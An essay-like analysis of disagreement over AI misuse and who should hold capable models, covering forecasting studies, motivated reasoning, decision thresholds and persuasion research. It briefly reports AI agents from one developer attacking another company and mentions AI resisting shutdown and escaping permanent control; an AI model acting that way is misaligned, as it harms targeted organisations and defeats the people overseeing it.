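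The pair most relevant to open models is two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. According to the language models' summary, LeCun thinks the dangers, including bioweapons, are overstated. He expects countermeasures to follow each new kind of attack, as they have in the past, and advances to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, because that would require extremely complex software to work without a single error for a century or more. He adds that there would be no second chance after an existential disaster.

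Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, so they share that value. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one. LeCun's position is close to a belief about the offense-defense balance, and it also happens to support wide access to AI. Yampolskiy's argument doesn't clearly favor either wide or restricted access, because if nobody can keep an advanced AI system safe, a supervised company can't either.

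Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons that speakers expressed, which may differ from the private reasons that led them to their opinions, and make no claim about why people argue as they do. A guest might oppose state power, conclude that AI is safe, and then look for technical arguments, in which case the transcript would contain only those arguments.

They also suggest that explanations based on worldviews and moral values would not predict so many disputes over causes and forecasts, but Kahan's theory does. Identity-protective cognition affects people's factual beliefs, so those affected by it argue sincerely about facts. Someone who dislikes licences, for example, argues that misuse is rare because making a virus takes laboratory skill that a chatbot can't supply, and he believes it. Beliefs about guns also divide along cultural lines, yet a similar analysis of the American gun debate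 would probably find many disagreements about whether carrying a handgun prevents crime or adds to it.

The small number of disputes over present facts also has more than one possible explanation. People can check whether a model passed a test last month, but not yet whether a forecast for 2040 is right. Honest people will disagree most when evidence is thin, which is also when people with a motive can most easily let it shape their beliefs.

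The podcast is also a narrow sample. One host chose the guests and the questions, many of the guests work in technology, and the three debates did not include misuse or open models as a separate subject. The researchers adjusted some comparisons for the speakers' profession and gender but not for their politics. The study is good evidence of what prominent people say the argument is about, but not of why they hold their positions.

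### Two months of argument about extinction

If AI experts disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, sharing evidence and arguments should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

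The study had 22 participants, 11 on each side. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other members of the effective altruism movement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating online and in video calls, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

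They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100:

| | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group moved by five percentage points, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI's dangers after the release of GPT-4.

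Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the failure to agree, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also didn't expect events in the near future to settle much. They looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring them closer to agreement. One of the best was whether testers would find that an AI system could operate on its own and resist being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

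The groups continued to disagree about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived on their continents. Researchers would call both of these worldviews, but they are beliefs about how the world works, whereas the worldviews in Kahan's research are preferences about hierarchy and individualism.

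The lack of movement is not strong evidence of bias. Suppose both groups had accepted a finding that was three times as likely if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't. By Bayes' theorem, the sceptics should have gone from 0.12% to about 0.36%, and the concerned group from 20% to about 43%. For a sceptic to reach 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Even people who weigh evidence perfectly will rarely encounter any that strong in two months of discussion.

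The groups' final estimates were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So a participant who seemed dismissive of the danger may only have doubted that AI would cause extinction this century.

For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether people they respected would change their minds. This could reflect the social pressure that Kahan describes, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence. The two explanations are hard to separate because people often want the good opinion of those whose reasoning they trust.

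Participants in other adversarial collaborations give mixed reports. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI study was unusual because it recorded numerical estimates before and after. But the researchers chose people for how extremely they disagreed, and asked them to estimate the risk of catastrophe from any AI-related cause, which is very different from estimating how much a chatbot would help a terrorist.

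### Advocates and the attack on Hugging Face

Advocates' beliefs are harder to track than forecasters' because advocates seldom give probabilities in their speeches and essays. Telling whether an advocate has changed a factual view requires a definite claim from before the new evidence and another from after it. It also helps to work out in advance what would count against the claim. The table applies this approach to several people on different sides of the argument over who should have the most capable AI.

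| Advocate | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Balance of power is "the foundation of safety" | Attackers repeatedly gain more than defenders from widely available models |
| Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan | Tools for finding software flaws help defence when anyone can use them | Break-ins rise after such a tool's release, and stay high after defenders adopt it |
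| Yann LeCun | Countermeasures follow new kinds of attack | A serious attack for which no countermeasure arrives in time |
| Derek Thompson | AI's dangers are unlike those of earlier technologies | Capable models circulate for years without causing more harm than older tools |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence | A proof that such control is possible; a period of safety would not be enough |

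OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack was relevant to several of these beliefs without favouring one side on all of them. Anyone who had doubted that AI agents could attack a real company should have become more worried about misuse. But the agents belonged to OpenAI, not to a criminal who had downloaded an open model, so anyone who had trusted large developers to contain their own systems should have become less confident that they could. Hugging Face's staff also needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack, which supports the claim that defenders need access to such models.

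A supporter of wide access to AI could become more worried about its ability to attack but also more confident that openness helps defenders, and so still support wide access. A supporter of central control could come to trust the current companies less and still favour central control. Both would have changed a factual belief without changing their policy position, so keeping the same position does not show that someone ignored the evidence.

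Zuckerberg's essay, which argued for wide distribution the month after the attack, doesn't show whether the attack changed his estimate of what AI can do to a company's computers. He may have raised it, or he may already have expected something of the kind, and he could have argued for distribution in either case. Supporters of open weights who cited the incident relied on the part about defence, which does support them. To find out whether they also accepted the less welcome part, one would have to ask how likely they now think it is that AI agents will break into another company, and compare the answer with what they would have said in June.

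Similar questions apply to the other side. An attack by AI agents fits Thompson's view of AI's dangers, but it fits less well with the idea that a few supervised companies would keep such systems contained. A supporter of central control could answer, perhaps correctly, that OpenAI needed closer supervision. That answer would be more convincing from someone who had said before July how much supervision would be enough, because otherwise any failure by a supervised company can be used to argue for more supervision.

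Some advocates accept facts that are awkward for their position. Gomes, for example, opposes restrictions but concedes that a model's safeguards can be removed easily. This doesn't show that he changed his mind, since he may have believed it all along.

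## How can a dispute about values be told from a dispute about facts?

An advocate who keeps the same position after new evidence may have ignored the evidence, or may have accepted it and found that something else still mattered more. A simple rule helps to separate the two by comparing the harm central control would prevent with the harm it would add. A person should favour central control when

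chance of serious misuse × share prevented × weight on misuse > added chance of abuse × weight on abuse

The chance of serious misuse is the chance that somebody will use widely available AI to cause a disaster within a fixed period, such as ten years. Misuse uplift and the offense-defense balance both affect it. The share prevented is how much of that danger control would remove. The added chance of abuse is how much control raises the chance that whoever holds the AI will use it to dominate other people. The weights represent how bad a person considers each kind of harm.

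Ana, Ben and Carla all think that control would prevent half of the misuse and add 2 percentage points to the chance of abuse. They differ in the other numbers:

| | Harm prevented | Harm added | Favours | Would switch if the chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% × ½ × 1 = 0.05 | 2% × 1 = 0.02 | Control | fell below 4% |
| Ben | 2% × ½ × 1 = 0.01 | 2% × 1 = 0.02 | Wide access | rose above 4% |
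| Carla | 10% × ½ × 1 = 0.05 | 2% × 3 = 0.06 | Wide access | rose above 12% |

A survey limited to policy questions would put Ben and Carla in the same group, although Carla agrees with Ana about every probability. If a study persuaded everyone that the chance of misuse was 10%, Ben would support control, but Carla would still oppose it because she already believes that figure.

Stronger evidence could still change Carla's mind. With a weight of three, she is close to switching and would do so once the chance of misuse passed 12%. If she weighted abuse ten times as heavily as misuse, that chance would have to pass 40%, and by Bayes' theorem she would need evidence about six times as likely if a disaster from misuse is coming as if it isn't. With a weight of twenty-five or more, no evidence about the chance of misuse could change her mind, since even certain disaster would not outweigh the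 abuse she fears. Evidence about the controller might, because if abuse seemed less likely, a lower chance of misuse would be enough to make her switch.

The weights can reflect beliefs about facts as well as values. Carla may weight abuse heavily because she cares more about liberty than Ana does. But she may also expect a tyranny to last for generations and a country to recover from an attack in a few years. That expectation is a belief about history, which she and Ana could debate with evidence.

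The rule also leaves out the ordinary benefits of wide access, such as cheaper research, and treats control as all or nothing. It doesn't describe someone who thinks that licensing software is wrong whatever the consequences. That person's position doesn't depend on any of the probabilities, so they have no reason to distort one.

### Borrowed numbers

Like Carla, Dan weights abuse three times as heavily as misuse, but like Ben, he tells people the chance of misuse is 2%. He may have noticed that audiences prefer "this is not very dangerous" to "I would accept the danger for the sake of liberty". Or he may have talked himself into the lower figure. Either way, his listeners will mistake his position for Ben's.

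Ben and Dan respond differently when new evidence persuades them both that the chance of misuse is 6%. For Ben, control would now prevent 0.03 of harm and add 0.02, so he comes to support it. For Dan, it would prevent 0.03 and add 0.06, so he still opposes it. Dan had said he opposed control because misuse was rare, so he now needs another argument. He might say that control would prevent only a tenth of the misuse, which would bring the harm prevented back down to 0.006.

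Dan keeps his policy even when the number he offered as his reason passes the point at which it should have mattered. This shows that the number was not his main reason, but it doesn't show that he was lying about it or that 2% was wrong.

Supporters of control can do the same thing. Someone who dreads terrorism and weights misuse three times as heavily as abuse would favour control even at Ben's 2%. If she quotes Ana's 10% in public and then learns that the figure is nearer 3%, she will still favour control, although a person with Ana's weights would stop favouring it.

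### Tests that can expose a borrowed number

The most direct test is to ask people what finding would change their view of the policy. Ben can give a definite answer. Dan, if he is honest, has to name a much higher figure than his argument suggests. But people can sound open-minded without risking their position by naming a finding that will never appear. And someone who says nothing would change her mind may simply put a very high weight on abuse, while her estimate of misuse may be accurate.

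Few people know their own switching points, so it is better to ask them to suppose one fact at a time. Ben and Dan should give different answers to "If everyone agreed that the chance of misuse was 10%, would you favour control?", even if both sincerely believe the chance is 2%. However, people may refuse to suppose something they consider absurd, and they may predict their own reactions badly.

Another test is to have people judge a study's method before they see its result. Researchers could describe the design of the novice laboratory trial and ask how much a result in either direction should count, then reveal the result and ask again. Someone who called the design excellent beforehand and worthless afterwards may have changed their judgment because they disliked the result.

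But a critic can have a good reason to change her opinion of a study after learning its result. Too few people in that trial completed the core tasks to settle much, and nobody could have known this from the design. A critic who thought less of the trial after learning this would be reasoning well. A surprising result is also a legitimate reason to look for mistakes. People who know who paid for a study may guess its result and adjust their opinion of the method before they see it.

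Asking people to bet on their forecasts tests whether they believe the numbers they give. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if serious misuse occurs within a year. Someone who believes the chance is 2% expects to pay out $2 on average, so they should be glad to sell the ticket for $5. Someone who says 2% but privately believes 10% expects to pay out $10, and will probably decline to sell at that price.

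He may have other reasons to refuse, such as a dislike of gambling. He may also sell at a loss because he thinks advancing his cause is worth $5. If he has sincerely talked himself into believing 2%, he will sell without hesitation, so stakes can reveal insincerity but not motivated reasoning. They also don't reveal his weights.

It is also hard to learn from such bets who was right. A year without a disaster is only about 1.09 times as likely on the 2% estimate as on the 10% estimate. Ten such years in a row would be about 2.3 times as likely, if the annual chance stayed the same. A disaster would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five, but a severe enough one would prevent the bet from being settled. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent events, such as the result of the next laboratory trial, would be more useful, although they bear less directly on the policy.

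A person's beliefs may also all favour the same side. The chance of misuse, the share that control would prevent and the chance of abuse are separate matters, so one might expect a careful person to find some that favour control and some that count against it. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* describes how people avoid uncomfortable trade-offs by deciding that none exist. In one of his examples, a socialist politician supports trade barriers because unions want them. Many economists argue that the barriers keep people in poor countries poor, but the politician is convinced that removing them would hurt those people too. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this tendency to see every consideration as favouring one side "belief overkill".

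Three beliefs can easily all favour the same side by chance. If each were equally likely to favour either side, and none affected the others, this would happen a quarter of the time. For five beliefs, the figure is one in sixteen. The beliefs may also not be independent. Someone who thinks that dangerous knowledge is already easy to find has a good reason to believe both that AI adds little to it and that restricting AI would prevent little harm. People whose beliefs all favour one side also have the clearest case to make, so they may be more likely to become advocates.

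The last sign is that a person's reasons change while the conclusion stays the same. An opponent of licences might first say that chatbots can't help with biology. After a worrying study, he says that determined attackers would get round any restriction, and after a restriction succeeds, he says that the regulator can't be trusted. Each argument could be correct, but together they resemble Dan's arguments.

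However, a position can rest on several reasons and survive the loss of one. Someone who gives both risks equal weight is right to keep opposing control even if her estimate of misuse triples from 0.5% to 1.5%. People also ordinarily choose different arguments for different audiences. But if a person became no less confident when the first reason failed, that reason was probably never supporting the conclusion.

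### Does a matching set of beliefs suggest error?

These tests are easier to use on opponents than on oneself. Someone who notices that her beliefs about AI misuse suit her politics also has to decide whether to trust them less, even if each one seems well supported on its own.

Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, argues that partisans should often be less confident in their political views. He considers nine political claims, on subjects including abortion, carbon taxes, the minimum wage and gun control. He calls them orthogonal because a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another. Yet in a survey of 406 people recruited online, opinions on the claims were correlated. For example, people who considered illegal immigration a serious problem tended to oppose stricter gun control. The correlation was about −0.39, roughly as strong as the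 one between height and weight among male college students.

Joshi compares American political disagreement to a hard physics quiz. Physicists would mostly give the same answers because they know the subject, while everyone else's guesses would be scattered, so only one cluster of answers would form. American politics has two clusters. If the people in one are right about everything in dispute, the people in the other are wrong about all of it, and it is hard to explain how they could do so much worse than guessing. Joshi thinks it more plausible that both clusters formed for reasons unconnected with the truth, and that neither is right about everything.

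A single mistake can produce many wrong answers if they all depend on it. An engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will get every landing calculation wrong. Joshi therefore exempts people whose views follow from one principle and names libertarians and Marxists as likely examples.

That exemption covers only part of what libertarians who oppose central control of AI believe. A principle about the proper size of the state can lead someone to oppose licences, but it is not evidence about whether a chatbot helps a beginner grow a virus. Joshi similarly points out that people who give priority to helping the worst off may support or oppose a minimum wage, depending on how they think it affects employment. So if a libertarian opposes licences and also believes that misuse is rare, only the opposition to licences follows from the principle.

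Hedden replies in *The Rational Partisan* that clusters of opinions needn't be suspicious. Suppose many people think for themselves, and each has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly. Each has only about a 0.6% chance of answering all ten of a set of questions correctly. But every other particular set of ten answers is even less likely, so the correct set will be the most common one among these people. Other clusters can form when followers copy all of a leader's answers. Someone who learns that she is in one of two clusters should then become more confident that she is right about everything, since the chance rises from 0.6% to about 50%.

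But Hedden accepts that on any question where the two clusters disagree, a partisan's confidence in her answer should fall to about 50%, unless she has evidence about which cluster is more likely to be right. That could include evidence about the question itself, or knowing whether she worked out her answers or borrowed them. He also suspects that his model is unrealistic in many respects. He and Joshi disagree about whether clustering is a sign of irrationality, but both give a partisan without such evidence a reason to be less sure of the answers her opponents dispute.

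In the AI dispute, becoming less confident is different from moving toward the political centre. If Ana and Ben each decide that the other is equally likely to be right about the chance of misuse, both should settle on about 6%, halfway between their estimates, rather than 50%. Ben would then join Ana in favouring control, while Carla would still oppose it if she accepted the same figure. If control threatened more abuse, the same exercise would instead lead Ana to oppose control, as Ben originally did.

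Joshi's argument also applies less strongly to AI than to his own examples. He argues that the pressure to moderate grows with the number of unrelated issues on which opinion clusters, and polls show that Americans' opinions on AI are still rather loosely tied to party. The argument applies more strongly to an advocate whose views on misuse, defence, abuse and China all favour the same policy.

### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

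A person can have the same worry about a single belief. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language and Harvard students to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He seemed to believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

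A belief's cause is sometimes also a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with the example of a man who believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and supports it. When someone is told "You only think misuse is likely because you work in biosecurity", the work may likewise both explain and support the belief, if it involves seeing what people can do with a model.

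White doubts that a belief's irrelevant cause adds much to the ordinary problem of disagreement. According to Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), he is suspicious of any rule that requires people to find outside grounds for trusting their own reasoning. Such a rule would let them believe almost nothing, because they can't set aside all their beliefs at once to check them.

Vavova proposes a less demanding rule, that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led to it. People don't need proof that they are reliable, so the mere possibility of error doesn't require them to revise a belief.

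She illustrates the rule with an invented experiment. You watch a short video, read some data, and conclude that pets help chronically ill patients. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images in the video led half of the participants to misread the data in favour of that conclusion, but they won't say whether you were one of them. You should become less confident, even if you read the data correctly. You can't use your belief that pets help as evidence that the images didn't affect you.

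Suppose Ben, who works on open-weight models, chose his employer over a security firm mainly because the office was closer to home. Everyone at his firm thinks misuse is rare, and everyone at the other thinks it is common. If he has no reason to consider his colleagues better judges, he should be less confident that misuse is rare. He can't favor his colleagues on the grounds that the other firm is wrong about misuse, because he has to set that question aside when judging who is more reliable.

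He could break it with a reason that doesn't depend on how common misuse is. If his firm publishes its failed safety tests and the other firm hides them, for example, he has a reason to trust his colleagues more. Vavova gives a similar example, in which Cohen learns that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic than Oxford's and so more likely to sway their students.

A person may also feel uneasy about where a belief came from without having enough reason to give it up. In *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors*, Yarandi calls these "gray cases" and argues that they give people a reason to address the worry. Ben, for example, could spend an afternoon studying the security firm's evidence. Joshi's account of polarisation suggests a similar remedy, since he thinks people who read only sources friendly to their side will naturally end up with its views.

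### Is it reasonable to believe people one trusts?

Hardly anyone can measure misuse uplift for themselves, so most people have to rely on others. In *Due deference to denialism*, Levy (2019) uses this reliance to explain why some people reject established science about climate change and evolution. He thinks they are often no less informed or rational than people who accept it, but defer to different sources. They choose these sources by looking for signs that a speaker is competent and means well. Once a subject becomes political, simply making a claim about it can lead some listeners to think the speaker is unreliable.

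On this account, people's beliefs can match their politics even if they have no wish to protect an identity. An opponent of licences hears a biologist say AI greatly helps terrorists. In his experience, people who say this usually want licences, so he takes the biologist for a campaigner and gives the warning little weight. A supporter of licences hears a programmer say the danger is exaggerated, and takes him for a lobbyist. Both are trying to avoid being misled. *Believing to belong*, which discusses Levy's view, describes such people as "epistemically unlucky" in the chain of people their information came through.

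*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people who only want to be right may still trust their own side more, because they infer that it is more likely to be right. If someone has found her party sensible on subjects she understands, it is natural for her to trust it on one she doesn't.

These replies defend the people better than the beliefs. A speaker's sharing my values may be a sign that he won't deceive me, but it doesn't show that he knows any virology. Agreement among friends can also mislead. If ten colleagues repeat the same essay to me, I have heard only one argument, and I should give their agreement far less weight than that of ten people who had each tested a model. And if the other side chose its sources just as reasonably, I still need an independent reason to think mine are better.

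Worsnip's review of *Bad Beliefs*, Levy's later book, describes its typical cases as beliefs that contradict a clear expert consensus. A person who distrusts climate scientists, for example, has made a mistake that others can identify. Experts on AI misuse have reached no comparable consensus on how much AI will help attackers or defenders, so nobody can yet say which side has had the bad luck to trust unreliable sources. The lack of consensus makes deference easier to excuse, but it also gives people less reason to be confident in what they hear.

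### Why a belief's origin does not show it false

Ben's belief that misuse is rare may be true even if he holds it because he dislikes licences. His motives affect only how much other people can learn from the fact that he holds it. If he would have said the same thing whatever the evidence, his opinion should not shift their estimates in either direction. A supporter of control who exposes Ben's bias has therefore removed an argument against her position without adding one for it.

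The same question can be asked about her. If Ben's dislike of licences makes his low estimate suspect, a fondness for strong government makes a high estimate suspect, and so does a salary from a company that would hold one of the licences. Worsnip thinks that the convenience of a belief should usually lower confidence in it, and he takes examples from both the left and the right, including a billionaire who has concluded after careful thought that income tax is theft.

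One side may be more biased than the other, but showing this takes evidence. Believing that one's opponents are the biased ones is itself very convenient. Joshi cites a study in which liberals and conservatives were equally prone to misjudge an argument's logic in ways that favoured what they already believed.

A statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's politics. Gomes, who opposes restrictions on open-weight models, had no political reason to concede that their safeguards are easy to remove, so the concession is better evidence than the same statement from someone campaigning for licences. A supporter of central control who admits that the laboratory trial found no significant benefit on its main measure deserves similar credit.

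People who lower their confidence may have opponents who don't. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, considers citizens who refuse to moderate how they gather evidence, and finds no fully satisfying way to deal with them. If Ana lowers her estimate from 10% to 6% out of humility while Ben stays at 2%, an official who averages their figures will get 4% instead of 6%, although nobody has learned anything new about misuse. Ana can partly avoid this by reporting both her own reading of the evidence and the lower figure she adopted out of respect for people who disagree.

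## What can be done if evidence does not settle the dispute?

Governments have to decide who may hold the most capable AI even if people never agree on how dangerous it is. Psychologists have looked for ways to make people weigh unwelcome evidence more fairly, mostly in research on climate change. Only moral framing seems to have been tried on anything close to AI, and there appear to be no tests of any of these methods on beliefs about misuse or the offense-defense balance. If these methods fail, people who disagree about the facts may still agree on what to do.

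### Pairing evidence with a welcome remedy

If solution aversion makes people doubt a danger, a remedy they like might make them more willing to accept evidence of the danger. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this idea in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England.

Participants first read a news story. In one version, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon emissions. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering, which means altering the environment on a large scale to offset warming, such as by spraying clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. A control group read about who should pay for a town's traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, based on two real papers, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. They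 judged how sound the research was.

Hierarchical individualists rated the research 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the story about emissions, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. The two groups moved closer together, but about half of the change came from people becoming less willing to accept the evidence.

The groups were also no closer together after the geoengineering story than after the story about traffic lights. In the American sample, the emissions story pushed them further apart. So the experiment is better evidence that an unwelcome remedy divides people further than that a welcome one brings them together. Even the first effect may be due to the pictures, since the emissions story showed smokestacks and a protest banner, while the geoengineering story showed drawings of new machines. The gap in beliefs about climate change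 itself did not differ significantly between the stories.

The team published the study in 2015 as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story misrepresented scientists' views. In the story, a fictional academy of scientists called geoengineering more effective than even stricter limits on emissions. If people accept evidence only because someone has misled them about the remedy, they have replaced a mistake about the evidence with a mistake about the remedy.

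The cautious lesson for AI is to present evidence separately from proposed remedies. A laboratory that measures how much a model helps people cause harm could publish its result without calling for licences in the same document. Someone who wants supporters of open weights to take the result seriously could mention better defences for hospitals, but this is honest only if they believe the defences would work.

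### Affirming people's values

Self-affirmation is meant to make unwelcome evidence less threatening. Before reading the evidence, a person writes about something they value, such as their family, and a time when it mattered to them. In theory, someone who has just been reminded that they are a good parent has less need to defend their politics.

Early results were encouraging. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010) describe an experiment in which people with strong beliefs about abortion conceded more in a negotiation over abortion policy after affirming their values.

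Later, however, eight research teams tried to reduce partisan bias this way in 11 experiments and found no detectable effect among the people who should have felt most threatened. The outcomes included factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and feelings about the other party. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined estimate for this group was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.006.

The teams applied the method to new subjects instead of repeating the earlier experiments exactly, and some of their samples were small. They also couldn't check whether the writing task made anyone feel more secure, because asking might itself have had that effect. The method may still work in some setting nobody has identified, but there is little reason to expect it to change beliefs about AI.

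### Changing the moral appeal

Moral reframing changes the argument rather than the reader's state of mind. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2013 that most environmental messages appealed to care and the prevention of harm, which matter especially to liberals. They wrote a message that appealed to purity instead, describing pollution as disgusting. Conservatives who read it expressed more concern for the environment and more belief in global warming than conservatives who read a message about harm.

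Several later studies, including one in Turkey, found similar effects. But Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) found none in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, a preregistered study of 705 Americans. They tested messages that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity. None did better than an ordinary environmental message at narrowing the gap between liberals and conservatives in willingness to conserve resources or learn more about protecting the environment.

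The two results do not strictly conflict. Feinberg and Willer compared purity with harm, so their result could partly reflect conservatives' dislike of the harm message. Kim and colleagues used a more neutral comparison and measured intentions rather than beliefs.

A much larger test had more favourable results. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tried 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to campaign, vote or give money for action on climate change. A purity appeal about protecting America's natural wonders from pollution was among the more effective, even with Republicans. But the study was about getting people to act, and someone can give money to a cause without changing their estimate of any risk.

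The closest study to AI tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. In three experiments with a total of 4,756 Americans, *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* found that moral and practical arguments were both persuasive. The moral arguments also made people more likely to see the subject as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical ones made them less likely to. According to the paper, moral arguments may therefore make people less willing to compromise. If a campaigner wins support for AI licences by calling open release a betrayal of the country, those supporters may later reject any deal.

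Reframing can also be manipulative. A writer who doesn't care about purity but mentions it to appeal to conservatives is choosing arguments for their effect. This is ordinary in politics, and it isn't dishonest if the arguments are sound. It is harder to defend when moral language replaces evidence. For example, an appeal to disgust or patriotism might change someone's estimate of how much AI would help malicious users without leading them to give the evidence more weight.

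### Science curiosity

Kahan had found that people who knew more science were more divided over climate change. Curiosity seemed to work differently. *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing*, by Kahan, Landrum and Carpenter, describes a scale that measures how much people enjoy learning about science, and an experiment on what they choose to read.

The Cultural Cognition Project describes an experiment in which participants saw two headlines, one reporting evidence that people were causing climate change and the other reporting evidence that cast doubt on it. The researchers varied which headline sounded surprising. Curious people were more willing than others to choose a surprising story that went against their politics. A moderately curious liberal Democrat had a 44% probability of choosing a surprising story that favoured climate sceptics, according to PBS's *Scientific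 curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*.

PBS also notes that the results do not show whether anyone changed their views after reading. The researchers measured curiosity but did not try to increase it, so curious people may have differed from the rest in other ways. A cheap experiment could test whether arousing curiosity helps when people read about AI. Half of the participants could see the novice laboratory trial described as proof that AI is safe or dangerous, and the other half could see it described as a puzzle about why AI seemed to help with some tasks but not others. If curiosity helps, more people should read to the end of the second version.

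### Conversations with AI models

Most of these methods give everyone the same text, but an AI model can respond to each person's own reasons. This may be why conversations with AI models have had some of the largest effects in this field. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A model then argued against that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the change was still there two months later.

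The participants had little reason to think that the model opposed them politically. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people do have a reason to think so. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

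Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Another group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party. The control group read nothing.

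| Warning | Average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Biased against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% interval for the stronger warning runs from 16% to 40%. The share of people who gave up the belief completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning that mentioned no party made almost no difference. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, as did strong and weak partisans.

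People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that people stopped listening. But a careful person who has heard that a source is biased should also ask harder questions, so we cannot tell from the transcripts whether people argued out of loyalty or caution. The study also measured beliefs only at the end of the conversation, and nobody has repeated it with other models or subjects.

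Most of the persuasive effect remained despite the warning, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct mistakes this way. But Costello and other researchers reported in 2026 that AI models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. The model in the economics experiment was also defending a professional consensus, and there is no such consensus on the offense-defense balance.

AI misuse is also an awkward subject for an AI model to discuss. Companies that would hold a licence and companies that release their models' weights both have a stake in the answer, so a warning about bias would be fair for a model from either. Researchers could have people talk to one model of each kind and test whether the two conversations together leave them better informed than either does alone.

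### Rules agreed before the evidence arrives

Two people who disagree about a fact can sometimes agree in advance on what to do once it is known. For example, Ana might put the chance of serious misuse at 10% and Ben at 2%, but both would tighten access if it were above 4% and loosen it if it were below. They could both accept a rule that does this, and each would expect it to produce the policy they already want.

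Carla agrees with Ana about the facts but fears abuse of power more than Ana does, so she would switch only at 12%. With a rule, they would still disagree, but only about one number between 4% and 12%. They could settle that by bargaining, without either having to pretend that the facts are different.

Nobody can measure the chance of serious misuse directly, so a real rule needs a measurable substitute. It might restrict any model that at least doubles a beginner's chance of success at laboratory tasks. The novice trial's later estimate, 1.42 times, is below that threshold but too imprecise to rule out a doubling. The models would therefore stay available if the rule used the best estimate, but not if it restricted every model for which researchers can't rule out a doubling.

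Thresholds move the quarrel from policy to measurement, but a quarrel about measurement is easier to settle in advance, when nobody knows whom the answer will help. Ana and Ben could agree on the tasks, the size of the trial and what to do if the result is unclear. For example, if 6.6% of beginners complete the core tasks without AI, as in the novice trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, compared with about 77 in that trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

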